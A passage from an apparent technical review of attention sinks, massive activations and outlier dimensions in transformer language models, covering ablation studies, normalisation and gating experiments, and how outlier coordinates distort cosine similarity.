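| Softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Softmax, extra key with zero value | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Softmax, extra key with value of length 20 | 25.9% | 1.5% | 3.71 |
| Sigmoid, weights not normalised | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights normalised to add up to 1 | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |

The extra key absorbs the surplus attention if its value is zero, but if its value is a long vector, the models go back to using the first token. The sigmoid results show that models need a sink because attention weights are normalised. In models with a billion parameters, unnormalised sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45% to 2% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

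Shi and colleagues dispute the emphasis on softmax, arguing that sinks follow from massive activations, which make the first token's representation nearly constant. The two explanations are compatible, because massive activations explain how a head can pick out the first token and softmax explains why picking it out is useful. Gu and colleagues' models with unnormalised sigmoid attention had neither sinks nor massive activations, so softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to one seems to encourage both.

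A head that concentrates its attention on one token can still be doing useful work. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a model on a task in which one token, at a position that depends on the content, holds information that all the others need. The model's two attention layers gave that token 93% and 97% of their attention, and redirecting this attention to other tokens caused large errors. Su and colleagues' definition requires a sink to carry little information, so it excludes such a token. Researchers can't distinguish this kind of token from a sink by attention weights alone, so they also need to examine the value vectors or intervene on the model.

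### Limiting how tokens mix

Attention averages information from different tokens, and many layers of averaging could make all the token representations alike. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks prevent this "over-mixing" by keeping many heads inactive.

Their argument uses a bound on how much a small change to token $i$'s initial vector can affect token $j$'s final vector:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_j^{(L)}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar{a}^{(\ell)}$$

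Here $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is an upper bound on how much any layer can amplify a change. A path is a sequence of tokens through which the change could travel, one step per layer. Each factor $\bar{a}^{(\ell)}$ is the sum of all heads' attention weights for one step, plus a term for the residual connection if the path stays on the same token.

The first token attends only to itself, so no path from a later token can pass through it. Attention to the first token therefore drops out of the sum for every other $i$. Sinks on later delimiters should also block most changes, because RMSNorm has erased nearly everything specific to those tokens. However, the bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it ignores that changing a token may also change where the heads attend.

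To test the theory, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". When they removed the BOS token, the change spread much further through the model's representations, and the attention maps became smoother. This fits the theory, but removing BOS may also disturb the model in other ways.

Li avoids that problem by removing the sink without deleting a token. Li treats a head's attention weights as a matrix and measures how much applying it repeatedly could temporarily amplify differences between tokens. In 99.7% of Llama-3-8B's heads, the amplification was lower than in matrices with the same weights shuffled within each row. Clamping the massive activations raised the measure from 1.4 to 7.4. Sinks therefore seem to limit how far a disturbance spreads. The measure covers only the attention weights, not the value vectors or residual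 connections.

These omissions matter because attention to a sink doesn't keep tokens distinct by itself. If attention output replaced each token's vector, a strong sink would turn them all into copies of the first token's value. Tokens stay distinct because the residual connection preserves their old vectors and the sink's value adds little to them. The mixing explanation therefore depends on the same short value vector as the do-nothing explanation, and describes what inactive heads do for the whole model.

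The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report evidence for both from the Llama 3.1 family and their own training runs. Other results are less clear. Among the families Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia tended to have stronger sinks in larger models, and even its 14-million-parameter version had sinks. In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, the share of sink heads stayed at 46% when the maximum text length was raised from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

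Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest instead that sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. When they trained a model to predict only tokens from position 1,024 onwards, the share of sink heads fell to 13%, while the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. This is only weak evidence that the model combines massive activations with few sinks on long texts, because they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, at positions where it had never been trained to predict.

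### One large token and the singular values

In the middle layers of many models, the matrix entropy of a text's hidden states drops sharply, which means that a few directions account for nearly all of their squared length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call this drop a *compression valley*, connect it to attention sinks, and prove that one very long vector is enough to produce it.

Let the rows of $X$ be the vectors of one text, without subtracting the mean. Write $M=\|\mathbf{x}_0\|^2$ for the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ for the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_0$, then the largest singular value satisfies

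$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M+\alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\ne 0}\|\mathbf{x}_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

The proof takes one step. $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest possible sum of squared projections of the rows onto a single direction. Choosing the direction of $\mathbf{x}_0$ gives $M$ from the first token and $\alpha R$ from the rest, so the maximum must be at least that large. Dividing by the total squared length, $M+R$, gives a lower bound on the top share:

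$$p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R} \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

Suppose the first token has a norm of 1,000 and 99 other tokens have a norm of 10. Then $M=1{,}000{,}000$ and $R=99\times 100=9{,}900$, so

$$p_1 \ge \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}009{,}900} \approx 0.990$$

Their corresponding entropy bound limits the effective rank of the 100 vectors to about 1.1. The result also depends on text length. With 9,999 other tokens of norm 10, the same first token guarantees a top share of only 0.50.

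The theorem does not determine whether the other tokens are compressed. In the example, the 99 ordinary vectors could all be at right angles to one another. Their effective rank would then be 99, the highest possible, but the full matrix would still have a top share of 0.99.

In real models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$ wherever compression is strong, so the first token's norm accounts for nearly all of the measured effect. They also report a correlation of −0.9 between layer-to-layer changes in this norm and in entropy, but the theorem makes a strong correlation almost unavoidable. The correlation between changes in the norm and in the sink rate is weaker, at 0.58, but more informative, because no theorem implies it.

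Leaving out the first token and measuring again directly tests whether that token causes the compression. Delisle and Tan did something similar for the first principal component (PC1), and its share of the variance fell sharply in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B. So the apparent compression in Llama came almost entirely from the first position. In Qwen, either the other tokens share a dominant direction or more spike tokens occur later in the text.

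This weakens part of the theory that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build on the theorem. They propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it for prediction. As evidence, they show that hidden states are most useful for classification at 25% to 75% of a model's depth, where entropy is lowest. But the enormous first vector is nearly the same for every text, so it can't help a classifier tell texts apart. For the theory to hold, the other tokens must be compressed too, and the entropy of the full matrix doesn't show whether they are.

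### Sinks with and without spikes

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested whether massive activations cause sinks. In Llama-3-8B, they removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the BOS token. The token's norm then stayed at most twice that of other tokens, and the sink rate fell from 85–100% to zero.

The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper describes the entropy scale both as normalised and as bits, and how much compression remains depends on which is correct. For 100 tokens, an entropy of 0.5 means an effective rank of about 10 if it is normalised, or about 1.4 if it is in bits.

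Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a different conclusion by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with various kinds of normalisation. Their sink ratio counts heads with a sink anywhere in the first half of the text.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| RMSNorm before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
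| RMSNorm on queries, keys and block outputs | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Both results can be true because the experiments test different things. Removing the spikes from a trained model shows what its existing weights depend on. Llama-3-8B learned queries that match the key of a spike token, and the intervention removes that key without giving the model a chance to learn another. A model trained without large spikes can learn to identify the first token in some other way from the start. The first token attends only to itself, so its vector tends to differ from the others even without massive activations.

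Gu and colleagues provide evidence that training can change which token becomes the sink. When they always placed the same token second or third in the training texts, that token became the sink. When they put random tokens in the first two positions, the sink shifted mostly to the second position. Attention sinks seem to require a token that the model can identify reliably, and massive activations are one way to mark it.

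Some of the four models are stronger evidence than others, however. A spike of 520 may still be large enough for the usual mechanism. If the other 4,095 coordinates are around 1, the spike makes up 98.5% of the vector's squared length, and RMSNorm still produces a nearly constant vector. The DynamicTanh model is stronger evidence because DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large value in one can't shrink the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that this model's heads still use the first token as a sink.

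Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report that in some trained models, sinks survive even when the ablation prevents compression. Shi and colleagues found that removing sinks completely from a trained model makes it perform worse, while weakening them improves its performance. The model's other weights may have adapted to its sinks, so this result doesn't show that a new model would need them.

### Gates, learned sinks and registers

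If sinks let heads do nothing, a model with a more direct way to do so shouldn't need them. *Gated attention* provides one by multiplying the output of attention by learned factors, which can be close to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in their 7-billion-parameter models:

| Gate depends on | Separate gate for each | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
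|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no gate) | – | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Token's current vector | Coordinate | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Token's current vector | Head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Token's current vector | Token | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Nothing (constant) | Head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Token's initial embedding | – | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

Attention sinks nearly disappear only when the gate can respond to the context and switch off individual heads. This is strong evidence for the do-nothing explanation, since it shows that sinks were providing this ability. In Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models, gated attention also slightly lowered the loss, from 1.964 to 1.957. The largest activation fell only from 6,000 to 2,800, probably because outlier dimensions remained.

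OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a *learned sink* instead. Each head has a learned number $b$ that takes part in the softmax but belongs to no token:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than one. Although $b$ is constant, its effect depends on the context. With $b=9.1$ and 999 tokens that all score 0, the weights on those tokens add up to only about 0.1. If one token scores 15, it receives almost all of the attention and $b$ has little effect. A constant gate would instead scale the head's output by the same factor in every context.

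Xiao and colleagues tried a simpler version with $b$ fixed at 0. This worked only partly, and the model still relied on its initial tokens. This may be because $e^0=1$ adds little to the sum over a thousand tokens, unless the head learns to give irrelevant tokens very negative scores. Adding a learned token to the start of every training text worked better. With that token and the latest 1,023 in memory, a 160-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 18.01, and keeping more initial tokens did not improve it.

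Studies disagree about whether learned sinks remove the usual ones. Qiu and colleagues found neither attention sinks nor massive activations on real tokens in GPT-OSS. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both in the 20-billion-parameter version, with sinks that appear and disappear from layer to layer because some layers can attend only to nearby tokens. They suggest that because the learned sink has no value vector, the model still needs massive activations to add a constant vector to its outputs. However, Gu and colleagues' models with an extra key and a zero value had no massive activations. Qiu and colleagues averaged over all layers, which could hide sinks in some of them but should not hide activations in the thousands, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

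Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, have sinks too. Su and colleagues report that these sinks usually fall on background patches with little information. *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, by Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), proposed adding *register tokens*, extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. The model can then use registers as sinks instead of background patches.

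Unlike a gate or a learned number, a register is a token with its own residual stream. Vision transformers usually let every token attend to every other, so a register can collect information from the whole image, whereas the first token of a language model can't collect information from the rest of the text. A register can also carry massive activations. In Gu and colleagues' language models, a learned sink token had massive activations, but adding an extra key with no token attached removed them.

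## Do the outliers carry information?

The claim that an outlier carries information can mean that the outlier's value varies with the input (*variation*), that removing the outlier changes the model's output (*dependence*), or that the model uses the value to represent content, so that later blocks treat two texts differently because the value differs (*content*).

An outlier carries content only if its value differs between inputs and later blocks respond to the difference. A model's dependence on an outlier is often taken as evidence of content, but doesn't imply it. For example, the formula $F = 1.8\,C + 32$ converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Setting the 32 to zero makes every conversion wrong, yet the 32 is the same at every temperature and contains no information about the weather. Variation alone doesn't imply content either. BERT's outlier coordinates vary with token frequency, but later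 blocks might ignore that variation.

Setting an outlier value to zero tests only whether the model depends on it. Replacing the value with its average keeps the constant part and removes the variation, so any drop in performance must come from the lost variation. Even then, the variation might matter only because it changes the scale of the other coordinates.

### Zero versus mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues applied both tests to massive activations. They changed the values only in the layer where the activations first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, below the roughly 40% expected from guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. But when they set the massive activations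 to their averages over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. They conclude that massive activations work as fixed biases.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on a wider range of models. They used separate averages for first tokens and later ones because the sizes differ. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for seven of the models.

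| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Across the seven models, the damage from setting massive activations to zero ranges from total to none, while replacing them with their averages harms none of the models. A model unharmed by zeroing may still need massive activations. In OPT, they build up over many layers, so later layers may rebuild what zeroing removed. Consistent with this, Owen and colleagues found a weak tendency for zeroing to do the most damage in models where the values appear abruptly and then stay constant.

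The mean test removed little variation, because massive activations change little from text to text. When they do change, they rise and fall together, and RMSNorm cancels this shared change. Later blocks therefore seem unlikely to extract content from the variation that remains.

The test changes the size of each spike but not which tokens have one, so the choice of tokens could still carry information even if the values don't. In LLaMA2-70B, numerals like "2" spike only in certain contexts, such as dates, and Owen and colleagues found spikes on words like "polished" and "cold" in some models. The choice of tokens can't carry information in LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token spikes.

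### One coordinate after fine-tuning

The mean test covers massive activations but not outlier dimensions, whose values vary much more. The main evidence that outlier dimensions hold content comes from Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff's *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks that each have two possible answers, then tried to do each task with a single coordinate. For this they picked the coordinate with the highest variance across 500 training sentences and searched for the threshold that best separated the two answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five tasks.

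| Model | Whole model | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% |

Classifying film reviews from a single coordinate of GPT-2 was nearly as accurate as using the whole model (91.7% against 91.8%). The best coordinate was not always the one with the highest variance. In BERT, on a task about whether a sentence answers a question, using only the highest-variance coordinate lost more than a fifth of the full model's accuracy, while using only the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance lost 0.56%.

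This shows that an outlier's value can vary with the answer after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains the network to make the answers easy to separate, so the result doesn't show that the pre-trained model stored anything in that coordinate. The experiment also never removed or swapped the coordinate, so it doesn't show that the model's own classifier relied on it.

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff also report that coordinates with more variance classify better. Some of that correlation is automatic. Suppose half the sentences belong to each class, the class averages on some coordinate are $\Delta$ apart, and the variance within each class is $\sigma_w^2$. The coordinate's total variance is then

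$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_w^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{4}$$

If the classes are Gaussian and $\Delta = 4\sigma_w$, a threshold halfway between their means classifies 98% of examples correctly, and the coordinate's total variance is $5\sigma_w^2$. If the other coordinates have a variance of about $\sigma_w^2$, this coordinate meets the paper's definition of an outlier merely because it separates the classes.

That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to encode the answer in dimensions that were already large. It may not need them, though, since zeroing BERT-base's two main outliers before fine-tuning, rather than after, reduces accuracy only slightly.

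### Large values in queries and keys

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, argue that a different set of outliers carries information, those in the queries and keys of attention heads. They compute the norm of each coordinate's values across all tokens in a text and call the coordinate a massive value if its norm exceeds five times the average for its head. Such a coordinate is large over the whole text, so it resembles an outlier dimension more than a massive activation.

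These large values appear in models that use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE), but not in GPT-2 or OPT, which don't use it. RoPE pairs up the coordinates of each query and key. At position $m$ it rotates pair $j$ by the angle $m\cdot 10000^{-2j/d_{\text{head}}}$. In a head with 128 coordinates, the fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per token, while the slowest turns by only 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens. The large values cluster in the slow pairs. Jin and colleagues infer that the values encode meaning, because position barely affects these pairs. But the clustering would fit a constant term equally well.

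To test the outliers' role, researchers replaced the largest entry of each query and key while the model processed the prompt. The table shows accuracy for Llama3-8B.

| Task | Intact | Largest entries replaced |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 76.9% | 4.0% |
| Finding a 6-digit passkey in filler text | 100% | 9.0% |
| Judging film reviews | 95.4% | 11.0% |
| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% |
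| Facts about sports | 95.0% | 74.5% |

Replacing other entries changed almost nothing. Jin and colleagues conclude that large values are crucial for understanding the prompt but matter little for recalling facts learned in training.

However, the replacement value was the mean of the entire query tensor, not the coordinate's own mean. Positive and negative entries largely cancel in that mean, so the test is close to setting the values to zero. Using zeros instead gave similar results (1.6% on the mathematics problems). The test shows whether the model depends on these values, which it could do even if they were constant. A large constant in a query can greatly affect attention because it multiplies whatever differs between the keys. Nobody has reported what happens when each coordinate is replaced by its own mean.

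Gemma2-9B's accuracy on film reviews fell to 1.8%, although guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. Losing information about the review can't explain a score that low. The model had probably stopped giving valid answers, which fits the repetitive text and high perplexity that Jin and colleagues report for this task. The contrast with factual recall is also weaker than it looks if the factual questions are yes-or-no, as they are in a later replication. Guessing would then score 50% on sports, and the disruption would have removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

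A test with false context is more persuasive. Jin and colleagues told the models, for example, that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Intact models scored about 50%, and models with their large values disrupted did clearly better, so disruption seems to make a model ignore its context. That would also happen if the large values only helped heads direct their attention and the content itself was in other coordinates.

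The replication supports the same conclusion. *Massive Activations in DroPE* (Africa, 2026) compared the standard Llama-2-7B with a version that was trained further after RoPE was removed. The version without RoPE still had 61% as many large query values and 89% as many large key values. Disrupting these values cut passkey retrieval from 100% to 0% in the standard model, but left it at 60% in the version without RoPE. The test used only 20 passkeys, and the second model was worse to begin with. Still, a model can retrieve a passkey with these values disrupted, so the passkey can't be stored only in them.

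### Outliers as a volume control

Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers exist to rescale the other coordinates. Take a vector with 99 coordinates of size 1 and a single outlier. For an outlier of 100, the root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{99\times 1^2 + 100^2}{100}} \approx 10.05$$

RMSNorm therefore shrinks the other coordinates to about 0.10. The last column assumes that the outlier has a learned gain of 0.004 and the other gains are 1.

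| Outlier before | Other coordinates after | Outlier after | Outlier after its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.95 | 0.04 |

Without the small gain, the normalised vector would have a length of 10 in every row. With it, the length falls from 9.9 to 1.0, and almost nothing of the outlier itself gets through. The outlier acts as a volume control for the rest of the vector. Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. If the outlier makes up a fraction $r$ of the vector's length, and its gain is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest gain $g_{\max}$, then

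$$\mathrm{RMS}(\text{output}) \le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\varepsilon^2 r^2}$$

Even a constant outlier can be useful. RMSNorm normally removes information about a vector's length before the next block. But if one coordinate of a 100-dimensional vector stays at 100 while the others double from 1 to 2, their normalised values rise from about 0.10 to 0.20. The outlier preserves information about the size of the other coordinates, so the model can depend on it even though its own value carries no information.

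The learned gains fit this account. The 0.004 in the example is the gain Qiu and colleagues found on the outlier coordinate of a 24.6-billion-parameter model, where most gains were close to 1. Attention sinks have the same pattern, with a large attention weight and a short value vector. The gains alone aren't conclusive, because the weights that follow could amplify the coordinate again.

Qiu and colleagues then intervened during training, using 2-billion-parameter models and 120 billion tokens. In the standard model, capping activations at 100 or less made training diverge, while a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. With gated attention, which removes most of the need for sinks, training did not diverge even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. Most of the instability therefore comes from disturbing attention rather than from losing outlier dimensions.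 The increase of 0.003 is too small to interpret with confidence without repeated runs.

They also moved the outliers' size into parameters with *PreAffine*, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before RMSNorm. With a multiplier of 7.19, the largest they mention, a coordinate of about 14 has the same effect on RMSNorm as an outlier of 100. In the model with gated attention, PreAffine reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. A fixed multiplier can't add information about a particular text, but it can amplify variation that remains in the smaller coordinate. The result therefore shows only that the outliers don't need to be large in the residual stream.

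*GatedNorm* gives the model a direct way to rescale. It computes a gate from the normalised vector $\mathbf{y}$ and multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate:

$$\mathbf{y}' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{y})\big)\odot\mathbf{y}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the vector to about 16 numbers. The largest activation fell to 430 and the loss to 1.951. In the larger model, the average benchmark score rose from 52.7 to 54.8, and every gain was within 0.73 of 1.

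The most informative variant used one gate value per token for the whole vector. It reduced the outlier dimensions about as much as separate gates for every coordinate, although it barely improved the loss. A single multiplier is enough to rescale a vector, but it would be a poor substitute for outliers that stored varied content. These results make rescaling the best-supported account of outlier dimensions in pre-trained models. They don't rule out that the outliers also carry some content, because Qiu and colleagues didn't replace the outliers with their averages or swap them between texts. They also don't explain why training needs the rescaling.

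### The conflict over Dynamic Tanh

If rescaling is essential, a model that can't do it should perform worse. *Dynamic Tanh* (DyT), the coordinate-by-coordinate replacement for RMSNorm, offers a test:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

In the example above, with $\alpha=\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the 99 ordinary coordinates become 0.76 and the outlier becomes 1, whether the outlier was 10 or 100. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) makes the same point about a related function: RMSNorm preserves the ratios between coordinates, while bounded functions flatten the large coordinates. Yet according to *SCALAR* (2025), the 2025 paper that introduced DyT reported that transformers with DyT perform as well as or better than normalised ones.

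Later experiments disagree. Lower is better in every row except the one for accuracy.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Measure | RMSNorm | DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 2B | 120B | Loss | 1.964 | 2.216 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 7B | 100B | Perplexity | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Owen and colleagues | 1B | 100B | Accuracy | 50.3% | 49.9% |

Qiu and colleagues report a loss increase of 0.259 relative to their model with gated attention. Relative to the plain model, which is the fairer baseline, the increase is 0.252, which corresponds to about 29% higher perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no degradation.

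The learning rates are the most likely reason. Qiu and colleagues trained their normalised model at $4.3\times10^{-3}$. DyT diverged at that rate, and of the four rates they then tried, it converged only at the lowest, $5\times10^{-4}$. The DyT model therefore differed from the normalised one both in lacking rescaling and in training at a rate almost nine times lower. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a baseline rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, which is below the rate at which DyT converged. Learning rates can easily matter this much. In their own normalised models, cutting the rate to a quarter raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8, equivalent to a loss increase of about 0.16.

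Tuning may also have helped. Zhu and LeCun, who wrote the March 2026 study with two others, had also co-written the original DyT paper. Owen and colleagues had to scale the embeddings for DyT to converge, and most initial weight sizes they tried gave much worse results. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding a method that controls the variance of the weights, which brought DyT back to 50.3%. But the same method raised the RMSNorm model to 52.5%, so DyT was still 2.2 points behind.

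The amount of training data matters too, at least in small models. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) trained models with 64 million parameters. On 1 million tokens, DyT had a validation loss of 6.82 against 9.32 for RMSNorm, because it memorised less of the training text. On 118 million tokens it was worse, at 4.31 against 3.64. Data alone can't explain the conflict between the larger studies, whose stated budgets are similar. (Sun, Canziani and colleagues give a budget of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to 10 billion.)

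Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than the one Qiu and colleagues make. Rescaling lets a model train at high learning rates, but a model can do well without it at lower ones. Their own results are consistent with this. With gated attention, DyT trained stably at the baseline rate, and its best loss was 0.084 above the matching normalised model's. Adding a gate after each DyT layer narrowed the gap to 0.018. They don't report a run with RMSNorm at $5\times10^{-4}$, which would show how much of the original gap of 0.252 came from the learning rate.

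## How outliers distort cosine similarity and other comparisons

Cosine similarity weights each coordinate by its size, not by how much the model relies on it, so an outlier dimension can dominate a comparison between two vectors whether or not it carries content. Methods that compare whole layers or models have related problems.

### Splitting cosine into coordinates

The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate:

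$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{x_i\,y_i}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}$$

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) both have length $\sqrt{101}$. The first coordinate contributes 100/101 to their cosine similarity and the second contributes −1/101, so the cosine is about 0.98. Without the first coordinate, the vectors point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel split cosines this way in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose representations all have 768 coordinates. They ran the models on Wikipedia text in sequences of 128 tokens and averaged each coordinate's term over 500,000 random token pairs. They then removed the coordinates with the largest average terms and recomputed the cosines. In the table, $r^2$ is the squared correlation between the cosines before and after removal. A value near 1 means that mostly the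 same pairs look similar before and after.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from largest coordinate | $r^2$ without it | $r^2$ without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
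| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates supply about 27% each, so removing one changes little and removing all three changes a lot. (The paper also reports $r^2$ without the top five. Those figures match the ones for the top three to three decimals in every transformer layer, so one set is probably a mistake.)

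### Raising the average or controlling the differences

A large coordinate can raise every cosine without affecting which pairs look most similar. Suppose one coordinate equals $c$ on every token and the others together have length $r$. If $\cos'$ is the cosine of the other coordinates, the full cosine is

$$\cos = \frac{c^2 + r^2\cos'}{c^2+r^2}$$

With $c=10$ and $r=1$, every cosine lies between 0.98 and 1. The order of the pairs stays the same, and $r^2$ after removal is 1. Subtracting the mean vector solves the problem.

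Now suppose the coordinate is 10 on half the tokens and −10 on the rest, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. The full cosine between two tokens is close to 1 if their signs match and close to −1 if they don't, whatever the other coordinates contain. This coordinate adds almost nothing to the average cosine but accounts for nearly all the variation between pairs.

Real outlier dimensions often have both a large mean and large variation across tokens. In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the other coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.77. If coordinate 667 were 180 on every token, the average cosine would be about 0.986. The measured average is 0.884, so the coordinate must be far from 180 on some tokens. The $r^2$ of 0.028 confirms that this variation controls the comparison.

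Much of the variation depends on punctuation and position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in the first position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while tokens elsewhere average 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. GPT-2's first token has massive activations, so some of these differences come from tokens with massive activations, although only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token.

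Euclidean distance has a similar weakness. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three coordinates with the most variance from layer 9 of GPT-2, the new distances explained almost none of the variance in the original ones ($r^2=0.002$). The paper describes an equally extreme result for XLNet, but its published Euclidean figures for XLNet and RoBERTa are exact copies of the cosine figures, so only the Euclidean results for GPT-2 and BERT are usable.

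### Large in cosine, small in predictions

Cosine similarity would still be a fair summary if the model also relied on the coordinates that dominate it. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured the change in the predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and averaged the divergence over 10,000 predictions.

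In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on predictions. This mismatch was smaller in BERT. Outlier dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary dimensions did, but far less than their share of cosine similarity would suggest.

Kovaleva and colleagues severely damaged BERT by zeroing the same two coordinates in every layer, whereas this test changed one coordinate in one late layer, so the results need not conflict. In GPT-2's last layer, a coordinate affects predictions only through its column of the output embedding table. If the entries in that column are small or nearly equal, even a large value barely changes the probabilities.

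Cosine can also mislead about whether two vectors hold the same information. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compares two vectors for each sentence, the average of its token vectors and the vector of a special summary token. In ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, the two were almost at right angles, yet simple classifiers trained on each performed about equally well on tasks about word forms, syntax and meaning. In RoBERTa, the two pointed in similar directions, but the classifiers performed very differently. This is probably because each kind of vector has its own mean offset, so the cosine between them depends mostly on the two offsets, which a trained classifier can ignore.

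### Standardising before comparing

Standardising gives every coordinate the same mean and variance before the comparison:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $i$ over a sample of tokens. Whitening, which the next section covers, also removes correlations between coordinates.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardising on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over at least 200 sentences and compared the resulting cosines with the ratings. Standardising improved agreement in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Alternatives were less reliable:

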